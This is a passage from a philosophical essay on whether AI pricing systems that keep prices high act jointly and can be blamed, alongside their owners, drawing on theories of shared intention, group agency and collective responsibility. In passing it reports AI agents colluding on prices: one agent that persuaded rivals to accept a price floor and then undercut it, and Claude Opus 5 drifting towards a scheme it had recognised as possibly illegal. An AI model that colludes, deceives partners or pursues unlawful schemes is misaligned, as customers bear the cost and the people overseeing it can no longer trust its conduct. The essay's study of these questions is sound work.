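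By her test, the owners in variant (a) clearly have no joint commitment. If one shop dropped to 1.63 overnight, the other owner might be dismayed but could hardly complain that nobody had asked first. Posting a price does not by itself express readiness for a joint commitment, since even Jack's and Sue's open declarations of what they wanted were not enough. Enforcement does not create one either. Melbourne's dominant petrol retailer could punish its rivals, but the power to punish someone is different from the standing to rebuke them. Variant (b) also lacks a joint commitment, because neither copy has expressed anything to the other.

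In variant (c), the exchange at least has the outward form of a joint commitment. One agent proposes a floor, the other accepts, and each has the other's message. Gilbert and Bratman would disagree about an agent that never meant to keep its word. Gilbert holds that people can have a collective goal that none of them personally shares, so Marta and José can be walking to the bank together even if each secretly plans to spoil the walk. The vending-machine agent that talked its rivals into a price floor and then undercut it by a cent could therefore have been party to a joint commitment and broken it, if such an agent can commit itself to anything. On Bratman's account there would be no shared intention, because the agent did not intend that they all keep to the floor.

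Gilbert also objects that Bratman's structure is unstable. In her reply to him, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, she points out that people can cancel their personal intentions whenever they like, so merely personal intentions seem too weak to hold a joint activity together. Bratman answers that, under the persistence condition, each party can trust the other to continue because each knows that the other's intention depends on his or her own. Learned coordination makes it hard to treat stability as a sign of commitment. Two programs with their learning switched off will hold a price indefinitely because they cannot change their rules, even though neither has promised or decided anything.

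### Coordination that nobody plans

Psychologists have studied how people coordinate without a shared intention. *Psychological Research on Joint Action* (Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011) distinguishes planned from emergent coordination. In planned coordination, each person has some representation of the outcome and of their own part in it. At a minimum, which the paper writes as "ME + X", the person realises that the outcome also depends on some other agent or force, but may not know what it is. In emergent coordination, people act similarly because the same perceptions lead them to the same actions, and they may have no joint plan or common knowledge.

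In one experiment, two people sat side by side, each swinging a hand-held pendulum at a comfortable speed. When asked to keep to that speed while watching the other person's pendulum, they could not, and tended to fall into time with each other, swinging either in the same direction or in opposite directions. People in rocking chairs also fell into time, even when the chairs had different natural speeds. Emergent coordination can also occur without people influencing each other. When a bus arrives, everyone who wants it moves towards it, because the bus offers them all the same opportunity. The people in Searle's park who run for the shelter are another example.

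Pricing systems can coordinate in both ways. Two systems that enforce are like the people with the pendulums, since each adjusts to what the other does. Two copies of a model with a fixed markup are more like the people running for the bus, since the same training and market lead them to the same price without either having to react to the other. Variant (b) could be either. Planned coordination is also possible, and it can be one-sided. The language model that kept its price steady to encourage a Q-learning rival to cooperate seems to have met the "ME + X" minimum, but the rival did not respond.

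Knoblich and colleagues treat emergent coordination as helping people act jointly, which leaves open whether it can ever be enough. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, define acting jointly without mentioning intentions or any other mental state. On their definition, people or animals act jointly when their actions have a collective goal. An outcome is a collective goal if some "state, structure or situation" coordinates the actions in a way that would normally help to bring the outcome about. Intentions can coordinate actions in this way, but so can the scent marks and signals used by foraging bees or fungus-farming ants.

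Their example for telling joint from separate action is a bear hunt. Hunters from two villages, neither aware of the other, track the same bear and happen to fire at the same moment. Neither shot alone would have killed it, but together they do. In a second story, two friends hide in a tree, wait for a bear and kill it in the same way. Everyone in both stories wants the bear dead, but only the friends coordinate their actions to kill it, so only they act jointly.

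On this account, two systems that enforce are probably acting jointly, because their learned responses coordinate the two prices and tend to restore a high price after a disturbance. The programs that answered a price rise with a price war would still count, since the definition does not require a structure to tell a rise from a cut. Deterred models are like the hunters from the villages, because each would charge the same whatever the other did. So premise 2 is false if Butterfill and Sinigaglia are right. But they distinguish acting jointly with a purpose from acting jointly intentionally, which requires reasons for bringing about the outcome as a collective goal. They also doubt that examples can settle the matter, because they met someone who disagreed about nearly every case they tried. They suggest that there may be several kinds of acting jointly, in which case Bratman and Gilbert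 could each be right about one.

Salomone-Sehr gives another argument against premise 2, using the example of passengers leaving a packed subway car. Salomone-Sehr argues that the line keeps to one speed because, once the passengers have found it, leaving it would make a passenger worse off. Each passenger's private plan to get out without a collision does not explain why the line keeps to that speed, since many different speeds would avoid collisions. The same reasoning applies to prices. The aim of making a profit does not explain why both shops stay at 1.81 when they could have settled at 1.75, but the cost of leaving 1.81 might, if the systems enforce it.

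The theory also allows for a planner whose plan others carry out without knowing it, as passengers do when they follow footprint stickers on a station floor. In variant (b), a developer would be such a planner if it trained its system so that the copies would keep each other's prices high. A developer that trained its system only to earn profit would not be, even if high prices resulted, because the plan has to work the way the planner intended.

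Salomone-Sehr suggests adapting the theory to cover the "collective behaviour" of creatures that cannot act intentionally. That term would apply to enforcing systems even if they have no intentions.

### An undeclared boycott

*Implicit Coordination* (Martens and Roelofs, 2019) discusses cases that fall between full joint action and separate acts that merely add up. In its main example, news comes out about a company's bad practices, and a few people stop buying its brand. Others notice the talk, get the impression that people around them are avoiding the brand, and cut back too, partly to do the right thing and partly to look good. Sales fall as they would in a boycott, although nobody has called for one.

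A shopper who took part might say, "I don't buy things that are produced unethically." Martens and Roelofs call this the manifest intention, the one people think they are acting on. The operative intention is the one that best fits what they do. Perhaps this shopper would have kept buying the brand if nobody else had minded, and would have felt let down to find that nobody else had stopped. Then the operative intention is closer to "that I and my peers stop buying it", even though the shopper has never thought of it that way.

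A case is closer to joint action the more the people's aims overlap and the more each acts because the others do. Campaigners in different countries who have never heard of each other may share an aim completely without influencing each other. People following a fashion influence each other a great deal, but hardly anyone wants the fashion to spread, and some hate it. The undeclared boycott has a fair amount of both features, so Martens and Roelofs call it quasi-joint action. They admit that such cases will often fail several of Bratman's conditions, but reply that he never claimed the conditions were necessary.

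When systems enforce, they influence each other strongly, but in variants (a) and (b) their aims barely overlap. Each works for its own shop's profit, and the Q-learning programs undercut a cooperative opponent when they met one. They are therefore closer to a fashion than to the boycott. Two systems that ignore each other's prices, and keep their own high because they misjudge demand, are even further from the boycott. Each responds only to how the other's price affects its own sales. Martens and Roelofs set aside this kind of influence, such as when a half-worn path across a lawn attracts walkers partly because it is easier to walk on, whoever made it. In variant (c), the messages suggest more overlap in aims, though they may reveal little, as when an agent undercuts the floor by a cent.

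The distinction between manifest and operative intentions fits the owners better than it fits the software. Suppose an owner in variant (b) sincerely says that the system is there to protect the shop's margin. But the owner bought it after hearing that the shop across the road had it, would be alarmed to learn that the other shop had switched its system off, and would then switch off their own. This owner's operative intention includes the other shop's high price. If both owners are like this, they are keeping prices high quasi-jointly.

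If each also realises this about the other, they may meet all of Bratman's conditions. Bratman argues that I can intend what we both do, even though I don't control you, if I can be confident that you will continue as long as I do. Software that reliably matches price changes would give each owner grounds for that confidence. The owners would then share an intention without having communicated. But each must also want the high price at both shops and act partly for that reason, so merely knowing that the rival has the same system is not enough.

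Martens and Roelofs think this matters for blame. They compare a large social effect with no intention behind it to the weather, which people may be upset about but which it makes no sense to resent. A shared intention makes resentment appropriate and allows finer judgements. For example, a harm may be callous if those who caused it foresaw it and did not care, or cruel if they wanted it for its own sake. When coordination is implicit, such judgements about the group are appropriate "at least to some extent", and more so the more its members' aims overlap and their actions depend on each other. A critic can therefore condemn a pattern of conduct without assuming a conspiracy.

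On this view, customers in variant (a) have no more reason to resent the two systems as a pair than to resent a bad harvest that raised the price. They might still blame an individual owner because, as Martens and Roelofs note, particular people can be at fault for failing to regulate an effect nobody intended. But where the two owners relied on each other's software, customers could reasonably call what the owners did together callous.

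### Whether this stretches "intention" too far

Some philosophers will say that an intention its owner cannot report or reflect on is not an intention. Martens and Roelofs answer with the everyday habit of walking into a room and flicking the light switch without thinking. Someone who does this is trying to light the room, and can flick the switch by mistake when someone is asleep there. They count an action as intentional if a goal and some representation of the situation explain it, and if one can tell its intended effects from its unintended ones. Even a spider crossing a table is doing something in this sense. Another objection is that the hidden social part of people's intentions may be too minor to bind their actions together. Martens and Roelofs partly accept this, which is why they use the term "quasi-joint".

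A Q-learning program may have intentions by their definition, since its table represents the situation and ranks the choices by profit. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, supports a similar reading with a quantitative measure. A system shows commitment to a goal if the measure stays high from some point on and falls substantially only when the system believes it has reached the goal or the goal is no longer feasible. The thesis also acknowledges that the idea of intention is contested in AI research, and cites a standard textbook that calls the search for a formal definition "the road to hell".

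But even if the program has intentions, it does not share one with its rival. The goal that best explains its behaviour is profit for its own shop, so the rival's high price is at most a means to that goal, and the customers' loss does not appear in its table. A broad definition of intention also weakens the link between intention and blame. The people in the undeclared boycott could, with some effort, notice what is moving them and reconsider it, and this is a large part of why it makes sense to resent what they do. Nobody resents a spider, because it cannot reconsider in this way. Whether any AI system is more like the shopper than the spider depends on how well it can respond to moral reasons, and a definition of intention cannot settle that.

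Learned coordination between systems that enforce is therefore joint action only in the sense that also covers foraging bees. Systems with a fixed or deterred price do not act jointly even in that sense. Variant (c) remains open, because nobody can tell from the messages alone whether they guide the prices or whether the agents can commit themselves to anything.

Premise 3 should be dropped, since the two owners who relied on each other's software could share an intention without any agreement. Premise 2 is false if bees can act together, but someone who rejects it for that reason cannot then use "acting together" as a basis for blame. In the sense of "acting together" that matters for blame, premise 2 still seems right, and variant (a) does not meet its condition because neither the systems nor their owners had any intention about both prices. This holds whether or not a shared intention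 requires an agreement.

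## Whether the systems themselves can be blamed

Perhaps each system is to blame for its own price, since it posted 1.81 when it could have posted 1.47, even if the two did not act together in the sense that matters for blame. People already blame some things that are not human, such as companies, though not others, such as cash registers. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that whatever makes a company fit for blame could in principle make an AI system fit for it too.

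### The parallel with companies

List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states representing how it would like things to be, and can act on both. Economists explain a firm's behavior by its aims and beliefs, and have no better explanation. List takes this as a provisional reason to think that the firm really has them, and applies the same reasoning to AI systems. A Q-learning program, with its table of prices ranked by profit, roughly fits the definition. Tran and Yu's fixed-markup model fits less well, because its markup stayed the same when the scale of prices changed, which the aim of profit does not explain.

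Blame requires more than intentional agency, since many animals are intentional agents and nobody thinks they are guilty. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) summarises three conditions for blame that List adapts from Philip Pettit. The agent must face a choice in which it may do harm or good, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. List thinks that a well-organised company can meet these conditions, because compliance departments and ethics committees let it judge what is permissible and act on those judgements. An outsider can object to what the company did and be given reasons in reply. In 2021, List claimed only that nothing about electronic hardware rules out an AI system doing this, not that any system could.

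In the pricing case, the systems face a choice that can do harm. A Q-learning program cannot judge that choice, because its table contains nothing about the customers' loss and no argument could add it. A language model is a harder case. In its vending-machine test, Claude Opus 5 moved towards schemes like one it had already recognised as possibly illegal. That lapse alone does not show that it is unfit for blame, since people who knowingly do wrong are the usual targets of blame. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) collects broader evidence that language models lack robust moral competence. They can fail to notice that a situation violates human values, express different values when the prompt is reworded, and answer inconsistently from one moral case to the next.

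A tester could look for the same weakness in a pricing system by telling it what a price of 1.81 costs customers, without ordering it to do anything. The tester would repeat this in several wordings and check whether the price falls each time. Keppo and colleagues tested a different ability, obedience, when they told GPT-5-mini not to collude and its prices dropped.

Control is easier to find. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) holds that an agent controls an action if, in similar circumstances, it would act with the intention to do so but not without it. The agent must also have alternatives, but it can be predictable and its algorithm can be deterministic. By this standard even the Q-learning program seems to control its price, because it would post 1.63 if its table ranked 1.63 highest. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes work by Frank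 Martela, who studied two language-model agents and concluded that generative AI already meets List's conditions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* replies that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It holds that responsibility depends on a stronger kind of free will, which also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values.

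### Aims that somebody else chose

The owners gave the pricing systems their goal, and Courtenage uses facts like this one to object to blaming machines. Suppose X secretly manipulates Y's beliefs and desires, so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y may still choose how to harm Z, and does what Y wants, but Y is not to blame, because X planted those desires. Courtenage argues that a machine's design has the same effect. It fixes the goal and the way of pursuing it, and the machine has no standpoint outside the design from which to reject either. Adding randomness does not help, since the designer also decided that the machine should act on the random result. A machine that can rewrite its own code has the same problem, because it judges each change by standards that came with the original design.

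Courtenage accepts that companies can be responsible but denies that machines can. Like a machine, a company has a design, which is set out in its articles and policies. But a company consists of people whose wills the design did not fix, so a board can adopt an environmental policy because its members care about the environment. Users and developers can change a machine, but they are not parts of it.

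List answers that nobody controls their own formation. Parents shape their children a great deal, but we do not normally hold them responsible for what those children do as adults, and a judge does not ask whether defendants chose their character. If an upbringing does not excuse a person, it is unclear why a design should excuse a machine. Courtenage replies that manipulation excuses only when it is total. A machine with a very general design, such as a robot told to make people happy and to learn for itself how to do it, might be free enough to blame. Courtenage does not say where the threshold lies.

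This concession weakens the objection in the cases where it would matter most. The Q-learning program can rank prices only by profit, so its design is total in the relevant sense, but it already fails the condition about moral judgement. A language model has absorbed a lot from human writing that neither its developer nor the shop selected, including whatever allowed Claude Opus 5 to recognise a legal problem. Telling the model to maximise profit gives it a goal without removing what it has absorbed, much as a sales target gives an employee a goal without removing what they already know and value.

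In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) sets a requirement that is harder for language models to meet. Erskine holds that a machine's acts are its own only if it can reflect on the code and preferences it started with and revise them for its own reasons. Erskine calls this ability reflexive autonomy and finds it in no current machine. A language model may criticise the instruction to maximise profit, but it cannot normally alter the training that produced the criticism. How far people can revise what shaped them is also open to question, though they do sometimes change their values over the years.

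Storrs-Fox argues in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that a company grasps moral matters through its human members. If AI agents take over some of the jobs, the company keeps that grasp, but it is culpable for a particular action only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing it about. On this view, a shop that has handed pricing over completely to AI agents might not be culpable, as a company, for charging 1.81, though it could still be culpable for handing pricing over.

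### Feeling and owning

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that an agent can be responsible only if it can take its actions as its own and answer for them. A thermometer with a wrong reading has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks that a language model's words, too, have meaning only to the people who read them, and that drawing the next word at random from a learned distribution does not commit the model to anything.

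This argument depends partly on how models learn. Keshet describes training as the prediction of human text, with no sampling until the model is in use. Tran and Yu's pricing models instead learned from the profits earned by prices they had sampled themselves. Their outputs therefore changed the models, unlike a thermometer's readings, which leave the thermometer as it was. But a model that learns this way is still far from being able to stand by a price or disown it.

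Other philosophers hold that only conscious beings are fit for blame. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies", and Robert Sparrow argues that a machine cannot suffer punishment in the way that responsibility requires. Courtenage answers both by comparing the systems to companies, which feel nothing, but customers still blame and boycott them, and courts punish them. Courtenage also points out that we don't usually hold young children or people with dementia responsible, though they are conscious. This shows only that consciousness is not enough for responsibility, which Véliz and Sparrow could accept.

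The first point is stronger, but it may hold only because companies contain people. Stephanie Collins accepts that an organisation can be responsible, but only if it has human members who can be aware, from the inside, that "I will do wrong". A fine on a company also takes money from people who mind losing it. A pricing system contains nobody who could be aware of doing wrong or mind losing money, so the parallel with companies gives weaker support for blaming it than List's three conditions suggest.

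### Whether blaming machines lets people off

List considers whether AI systems can be responsible mainly because there may otherwise be nobody who can adequately bear responsibility for some harms. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and killed almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a fitting extent. Treating the company itself as responsible would have helped. But List warns that the absence of a responsible human does not prove that something else is responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage without any human, or the hurricane itself, being to blame.

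Erskine thinks that describing machines as responsible already does harm. People who work with automated systems tend to accept the computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, and to feel less responsible for what follows. If they think they share responsibility with a machine that cannot bear any, no one takes responsibility for the machine's supposed share. A shop owner who says "the system sets the prices" may be making this mistake.

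List agrees that nobody should escape responsibility because "the algorithm did it", but does not treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so blaming the machine need not reduce the owner's share. People answer for their own roles in operating, authorising or designing a system, so an owner who authorised a pricing system answers for that whether or not anyone also blames the system. Waltermann, writing about legal responsibility, likewise calls it a misconception that holding AI systems responsible would let others hide behind them. Erskine could accept all this and still worry, because the worry is partly about what people feel responsible for. Owners may well feel less responsible when they hear that the software is to blame, even if they have no right to.

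### Two systems as one agent

Perhaps the pair is to blame even though neither system is. On List and Pettit's account, a group is an agent if its organisation gives it its own aims and judgements and a means of acting on them. A voting rule or a chain of command combines the members' views into a group view, which may be one that no member holds. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. List gives the examples of workers on strike and villagers who together provide a public good. They may share intentions, but they remain separate agents.

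Two rival pricing systems have less in common than the strikers. No procedure uses both systems' records to set a price for the pair, so if the wholesale cost rose from 1.00 to 1.20, each would respond on its own. The agents in variant (c) come closer to acting as a body, because they could use their messages to settle one new question after another and then act on the results. Settling a single price floor, though, is more like signing a treaty than forming a government. Erskine makes a similar distinction between states, which can be responsible as bodies, and loose groupings such as the G7, which lack the procedures to decide anything as a body. Blame for what such a grouping does belongs to its members.

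### The causal test of collective agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) looks only at behaviour and doesn't require a visible procedure. It counts several agents as one if a simpler model, with a single agent in their place, correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone interferes with the group.

1. Describe the separate agents, and how each chooses given how everything else works.
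2. Propose a single agent with a goal, and a rule for translating the group's choices, and any interference with the group, into the single-agent model.
3. Interfere with the group, for example by changing the payoffs. The translated result must be what the single-agent model predicts for the translated interference. This must hold for every interference that the rule covers.

Their smallest example has two agents who each choose between two options and receive the same payoff. The last column of the table shows the two shops in the same form. The low option is 1.63, the high option is 1.81, and each shop's profit at 1.81 is set to 100.

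| Choices | Shared payoff in the example | Profits of the two shops |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 1 | 86 and 86 |
| One low, one high | 0 | 112 for the low price, 70 for the high |
| Both high | 2 | 100 and 100 |

Suppose each agent in the example picks whatever is best given the other's choice. Both picking high is then stable, but so is both picking low, because neither agent gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick high. Because the two agents can settle on low, they are not one agent, even though they have exactly the same goal. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt, both pick high and the pair passes the test for being one agent.

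The shops fail under either rule. A single agent that wanted the highest combined profit would charge 1.81 at both shops, for a total profit of 200. But each shop earns more by charging 1.63, whichever of the two prices the other charges. Two systems that consider only the current period therefore both charge 1.63 and earn 86 each, and expecting the rival to adapt doesn't change that result. Systems that enforce the higher price can stay at 1.81, the single agent's price, as long as nobody interferes.

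Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did interfere by forcing a price rise, and their Q-learning programs usually responded with a price cut. An agent pursuing the two shops' combined profit would have no reason to do that. Their experiment was not the formal test, but it addressed a similar question, and most pairs did not behave like a single agent with that goal.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, a group can be an agent only in a trivial sense if each part's rule of behaviour stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the model. This appears to cover two fixed-markup models, and also two Q-learning programs with their learning switched off. Those programs may still match each other's prices, but their tables no longer change when costs or demand do. Programs that are still learning do change their rules, but the framework describes settled states, and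 Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not naturally handle learning itself or strategies that cycle. They suggest relaxing the standard of rationality for agents that are only roughly optimal.

Some groups do pass, and their parts need not share a goal. In a common type of learning program, one part predicts rewards and another picks the action with the best prediction. Neither part pursues the reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens and tried to predict how much each country would pollute after its citizens' preferences changed. Compared with predicting no change, treating each country as a single agent reduced the error by 89 per cent when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it fits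 List and Pettit's view that whether a group counts as an agent depends on how it combines its members' opinions.

A pair of pricing systems that passed the test would also have to be able to judge right and wrong before they could be blamed, because the reward-seeking program passes too and nobody would blame it for anything.

### One system in two shops

In variant (b), copies of one system serve both shops, so it is not obvious how many agents there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat this kind of counting as a problem for liability. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* discusses one model trained both to write code and to criticise it. It can be useful to think of the model as two agents if it can tell the two contexts apart and behaves differently in each, but there is no reason to do so if it can't tell them apart, because then it can't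 behave differently.

By that standard, the copies in the two shops look like one agent, because the same training produced both and they do the same kind of task. By List's definition, they look like two, because each has its own record of past prices and works for its own shop's profit. Tran and Yu's price collapses support counting two, since one agent with one goal would be unlikely to undercut itself the way those copies undercut each other.

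Whether to count one agent or two also depends on what someone changes. New instructions from one shop affect only that shop's copy, while retraining the model affects both. There are therefore two agents to consider when explaining why one shop charged 1.81 on a given day, but the tendency of both systems towards high prices has to be explained by examining the one product they share. If the developer's system instead set both prices centrally to maximise combined profit, it would be a single agent, but variant (b) excludes this. Counting one agent would not make blame any easier, because a system that cannot judge a price does not gain that ability by operating at a second shop.

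### What a penalty could achieve

Someone who doesn't think a system deserves punishment might still want to penalise it to change its behaviour. A fine changes a Q-learning program's behaviour only if somebody subtracts it from the profits the program learns from. Deducting more than 14 per cent of profit for every period at 1.81 would make 1.63 the better price for both shops. But this amounts to changing the training, which the owner or developer has to do, and it has no effect once learning is off. A language model might lower its price if a reprimand is added to its prompt, but only for as long as the reprimand stays there, and the other shop's copy of the model will not have it in its prompt.

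A penalty might have more force if the system had something to lose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run, and that could hold property, make contracts and be sued. AI agents need resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals, so the threat of confiscating the A-corp's assets could deter them, but only if they plan ahead to avoid the loss. The systems in the pricing case own nothing, and the 34,000 a month goes to the shops.

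Holding systems responsible for their prices could also influence the people who build them. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or humans take on that responsibility. Developers could try to make a system fit by programming in moral rules or by training it on examples of good decisions. In pricing, a fixed cap would be easy to check but would treat fair and unfair price rises alike. A system trained on examples might distinguish them better, but its behavior would be harder to verify in advance.

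Finding that a system did wrong may also make it easier to hold its owner liable. Some scholars want deployers to be liable for AI agents as employers are for their employees, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that an employer is liable only when the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong). Breaches by the system itself could meet that condition if the law recognised them. A referee quoted in List's paper adds that negligence law applies an objective standard to conduct, so a system's conduct could count as wrongful even if the system did not understand moral reasons.

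## Blaming a group that never organised itself

The two owners are better candidates for blame than their systems, since a shop owner can clearly respond to moral reasons. As a pair, however, they are an unorganised group with no common procedure for making decisions, and in variant (a) they have never acted together. If joint responsibility requires acting together, as premise 1 holds, they are not jointly responsible in that variant. Virginia Held's 1970 argument about people who fail to act together challenges that premise.

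### Strangers in a subway car

In one of Held's examples, a few strangers in a subway car watch a bully beat up a defenceless person and do nothing. Held thought that such people can be responsible as a collection for failing to act when it is obvious what they should do. When it is less obvious, as with the three passers-by who could not agree on how to help the trapped man, they can be responsible for failing to turn themselves into a group that could decide.

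Held required the collection to be aware of the moral nature of what it was doing, but fairly little awareness was enough. Someone who throws an explosive through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even without knowing that anyone was home. They would not be responsible for ringing a doorbell that set off a bomb nobody could have known about. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, quotes Held as saying that this involves no mysterious group mind. We can say that the passengers knew what was happening even if we cannot check each one.

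Held added that the blame reaches every member, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid disagrees, and changes the story so that the bully could beat any one passenger but not two. It is then unclear what each passenger is to blame for, since subduing the bully alone would be impossible and coming to the victim's aid alone would be too dangerous to require. Each could be blamed for not rallying the others, but that is a different failure from the group's failure to act. Schmid then imagines a passenger who phones the police and begs the others for help while they all look away. This passenger did nothing wrong but still belongs to the group that failed.

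The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Joel Feinberg's four kinds of group responsibility, which help show what Held was claiming. The last column applies each kind to shops that use learning systems.

| Whose fault it is | Example | Among the shops |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few members, but the whole group is liable | A clan answers for one member's wrong | Every shop with such a system pays compensation, however careful it was |
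| Every member, though not all of them cause harm | Many people drive home drunk and one hits somebody | Every owner runs an untested system, and prices rise in some towns only |
| Every member, and each contributes | A looting mob | Both owners know what the price does to customers and leave it alone |
| The group itself, independently of its members | A company | Hard to find, since nothing joins the two shops |

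Held spread the blame over every passenger, which puts the subway car in the third row and makes it easy to reply that blaming the group adds nothing. Schmid's helpful passenger moves the case closer to the fourth row, because the group failed even though one member was blameless.

Schmid retells a purer example from Sara Rachel Chant. Three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby dies of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up the last sip from a flask, but anyone who lowers a gun may be shot. Chant blames none of them individually and holds the three responsible together. The danger of being shot excuses each of them in a way that losing some profit does not excuse an owner whose system punishes price cuts. Such owners might still like the comparison, since whoever cuts first loses money, but that loss is much less serious than being shot.

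### Whether a group that cannot decide can have a duty

Stephanie Collins thinks that even an organisation can be responsible only if it has human members. She also argues that a group without a decision procedure cannot have duties, an argument Björnsson reconstructs in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*.

1. Whoever has a duty must be able to fulfil it, which means acting for the reasons that make it a duty and not just happening to do the right thing.
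2. Acting for those reasons takes a decision.
3. A group can decide only if its members are united under a procedure for deciding.

The two owners have no such procedure, so as a pair they would have no duty to lower the price.

Björnsson argues against the second and third steps together. Someone who finds a stranger's wallet and never considers keeping it has fulfilled a duty, apparently without deciding anything. Collins can reply that a decision may be tacit or unconscious, but then a group may also be able to decide without a procedure. For example, when a swimmer gets into trouble, one stranger on the beach wades out, others follow, and they form a human chain. They respond to the danger and to what they can do about it, without having agreed on a procedure. Collins can't exclude such groups by requiring that a group be able to decide at once, because the strangers need only a moment,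 while some parliamentary procedures take years.

Collins instead gives the duties to individuals. *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) proposes that when only an organised group could do what morality requires, and no such group exists, individuals may each have a duty to take steps towards forming one. Björnsson offers two cases against treating group duties as shorthand for these individual duties. In the first, passengers on a small ferry could capsize it by all moving from side to side in rhythm. They surely have a duty not to, although none of them needs to organise anything. In the second, three people could save a swimmer, but two of them would refuse whatever the third did. Björnsson thinks the three still ought to save the swimmer, but it seems wrong to say that the third has a duty to appeal to the others when that could achieve nothing.

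On Björnsson's own account, a group is obliged to do something when doing it is morally important and would come about, in a normal way, if its members cared as much as morality can demand of them. This fits the shops fairly well, because a duty not to overcharge is like the duty not to capsize the ferry. Two owners who cared enough about their customers might look into what their systems were doing and cap the price. But it is hard to say how much they have to care. Most people think a shopkeeper may charge more than the lowest price that would keep the shop open, so showing that 1.81 is too much takes further argument.

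Other philosophers separate responsibility from duty. *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) argues that several people's breaches of their own duties can add up to a wrong for which only the group is responsible, even if the group had no duty to breach. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, argues that more kinds of group can be responsible than most theories allow, on the grounds that people resent even groups that lack some of the capacities of a well-organised one. But the fact that people resent a group does not show that the group deserves it. *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022) avoids this problem by assessing whether a disorganised group has an irresponsible character, instead of whether it is responsible for a particular act. A trade in which everyone runs untested pricing software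 could fairly be called irresponsible in this sense, but that does little to settle who should answer for the 34,000.

### Knowing what "we" should do

Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, agrees with Held that an unorganised group can be to blame, but requires more than a missed opportunity to help. Blame for a group falls on its members, so something must distinguish them from bystanders who also failed to help. Petersson rejects a comparison with strict liability, the legal rule that makes a producer pay for a defective product even if the producer was not at fault. That rule exists mainly to compensate people and prevent harm, and it does not depend on guilt.

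Under Petersson's condition, a group jointly fails to act only if its members think of it as a single cause with powers of its own, and these thoughts about what "we" could do help to explain the failure. Members can think this way without supposing that the group intends anything, just as people say that an acid acts on a metal without supposing that the acid intends to. The condition is weaker than requiring a shared intention, since nobody has to intend that the others intend anything. Three versions of one accident show how it works. Someone lies trapped under a girder that two people could lift together, but they never lift it.

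- They had no way to communicate. Nobody is to blame.
- One or both refused to consider what they could do together. Whoever refused is individually to blame.
- They agreed to lift together but argued about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim died. The pair may be to blame as a pair.

In variant (a), neither owner has considered what the two shops could do about their prices, so the third version does not apply. An owner who suspects that the rival's system is keeping the price high, and prefers not to think about it, resembles someone who refuses in the second version. For the pair to be at fault, the owners would have to do something like meet at a trade fair, agree that their prices look odd and that they ought to have the systems checked, and then spend a year disagreeing about who should do it.

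Schmid thinks the missing condition for blame is self-knowledge. The physicist Ernst Mach once boarded a bus and saw a shabby man in a mirror without recognising himself. If the man in the mirror had been rudely blocking an elderly passenger's way, Mach would have known that the man was doing wrong but not that he himself was, and for Schmid that is not enough for blame. A shop owner is in the same position if he reads about shops that overcharge through their software and disapproves of them without realising that his own shop is one.

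Schmid argues that the members of a group must know together that this is something *we* should do. They need a shared moral outlook and joint attention, meaning that they notice the problem together and not just individually. They do not need a decision rule or a joint commitment. If one passenger calls for help and another refuses, the failure still belongs to both, but the blame passes to the one who refused, who is guilty both of not rallying the group and of keeping it from doing right.

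Schmid insists that this plural knowledge is more than ordinary knowledge that each person has and knows the others to have, but it is hard to say what it adds, and a sceptic may think the ordinary knowledge is enough. The dispute makes little difference to the shops, because two owners who have never discussed their prices and do not know what their systems are doing have neither kind of knowledge.

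If Held, Petersson and Schmid are right about the strangers, premise 1 is false as it stands, because people can be jointly to blame for something they should have done together but did not. A weaker version would still hold, on which parties are jointly to blame only if they acted together or recognised together what they ought to do, neither of which the owners in variant (a) did.

### Taking part without making a difference

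So far, much of the owners' defence has been their ignorance. Now suppose there are forty shops instead of two, the owners know what is happening, and each says truthfully that one shop more or less would hardly affect prices. Christopher Kutz's complicity principle answers this kind of excuse. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the principle is that people who intentionally take part in a wrong others do, or a harm others cause, are accountable for what they all do together, whatever difference their own part made.

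Kutz's example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. An airman could say that the city would have burned even without him. Levine replies that the airman still has a moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks, and that this connection calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. An airman who was indifferent because he had not changed the number of dead would be morally defective.

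For Kutz, taking part means intending to do one's share of something collective. The airmen plainly had that intention, as did the two owners who each relied on the other's software to keep prices high. The principle does not apply to an owner in variant (a) who wanted only a profitable shop, because that owner did not intend to contribute to anything collective.

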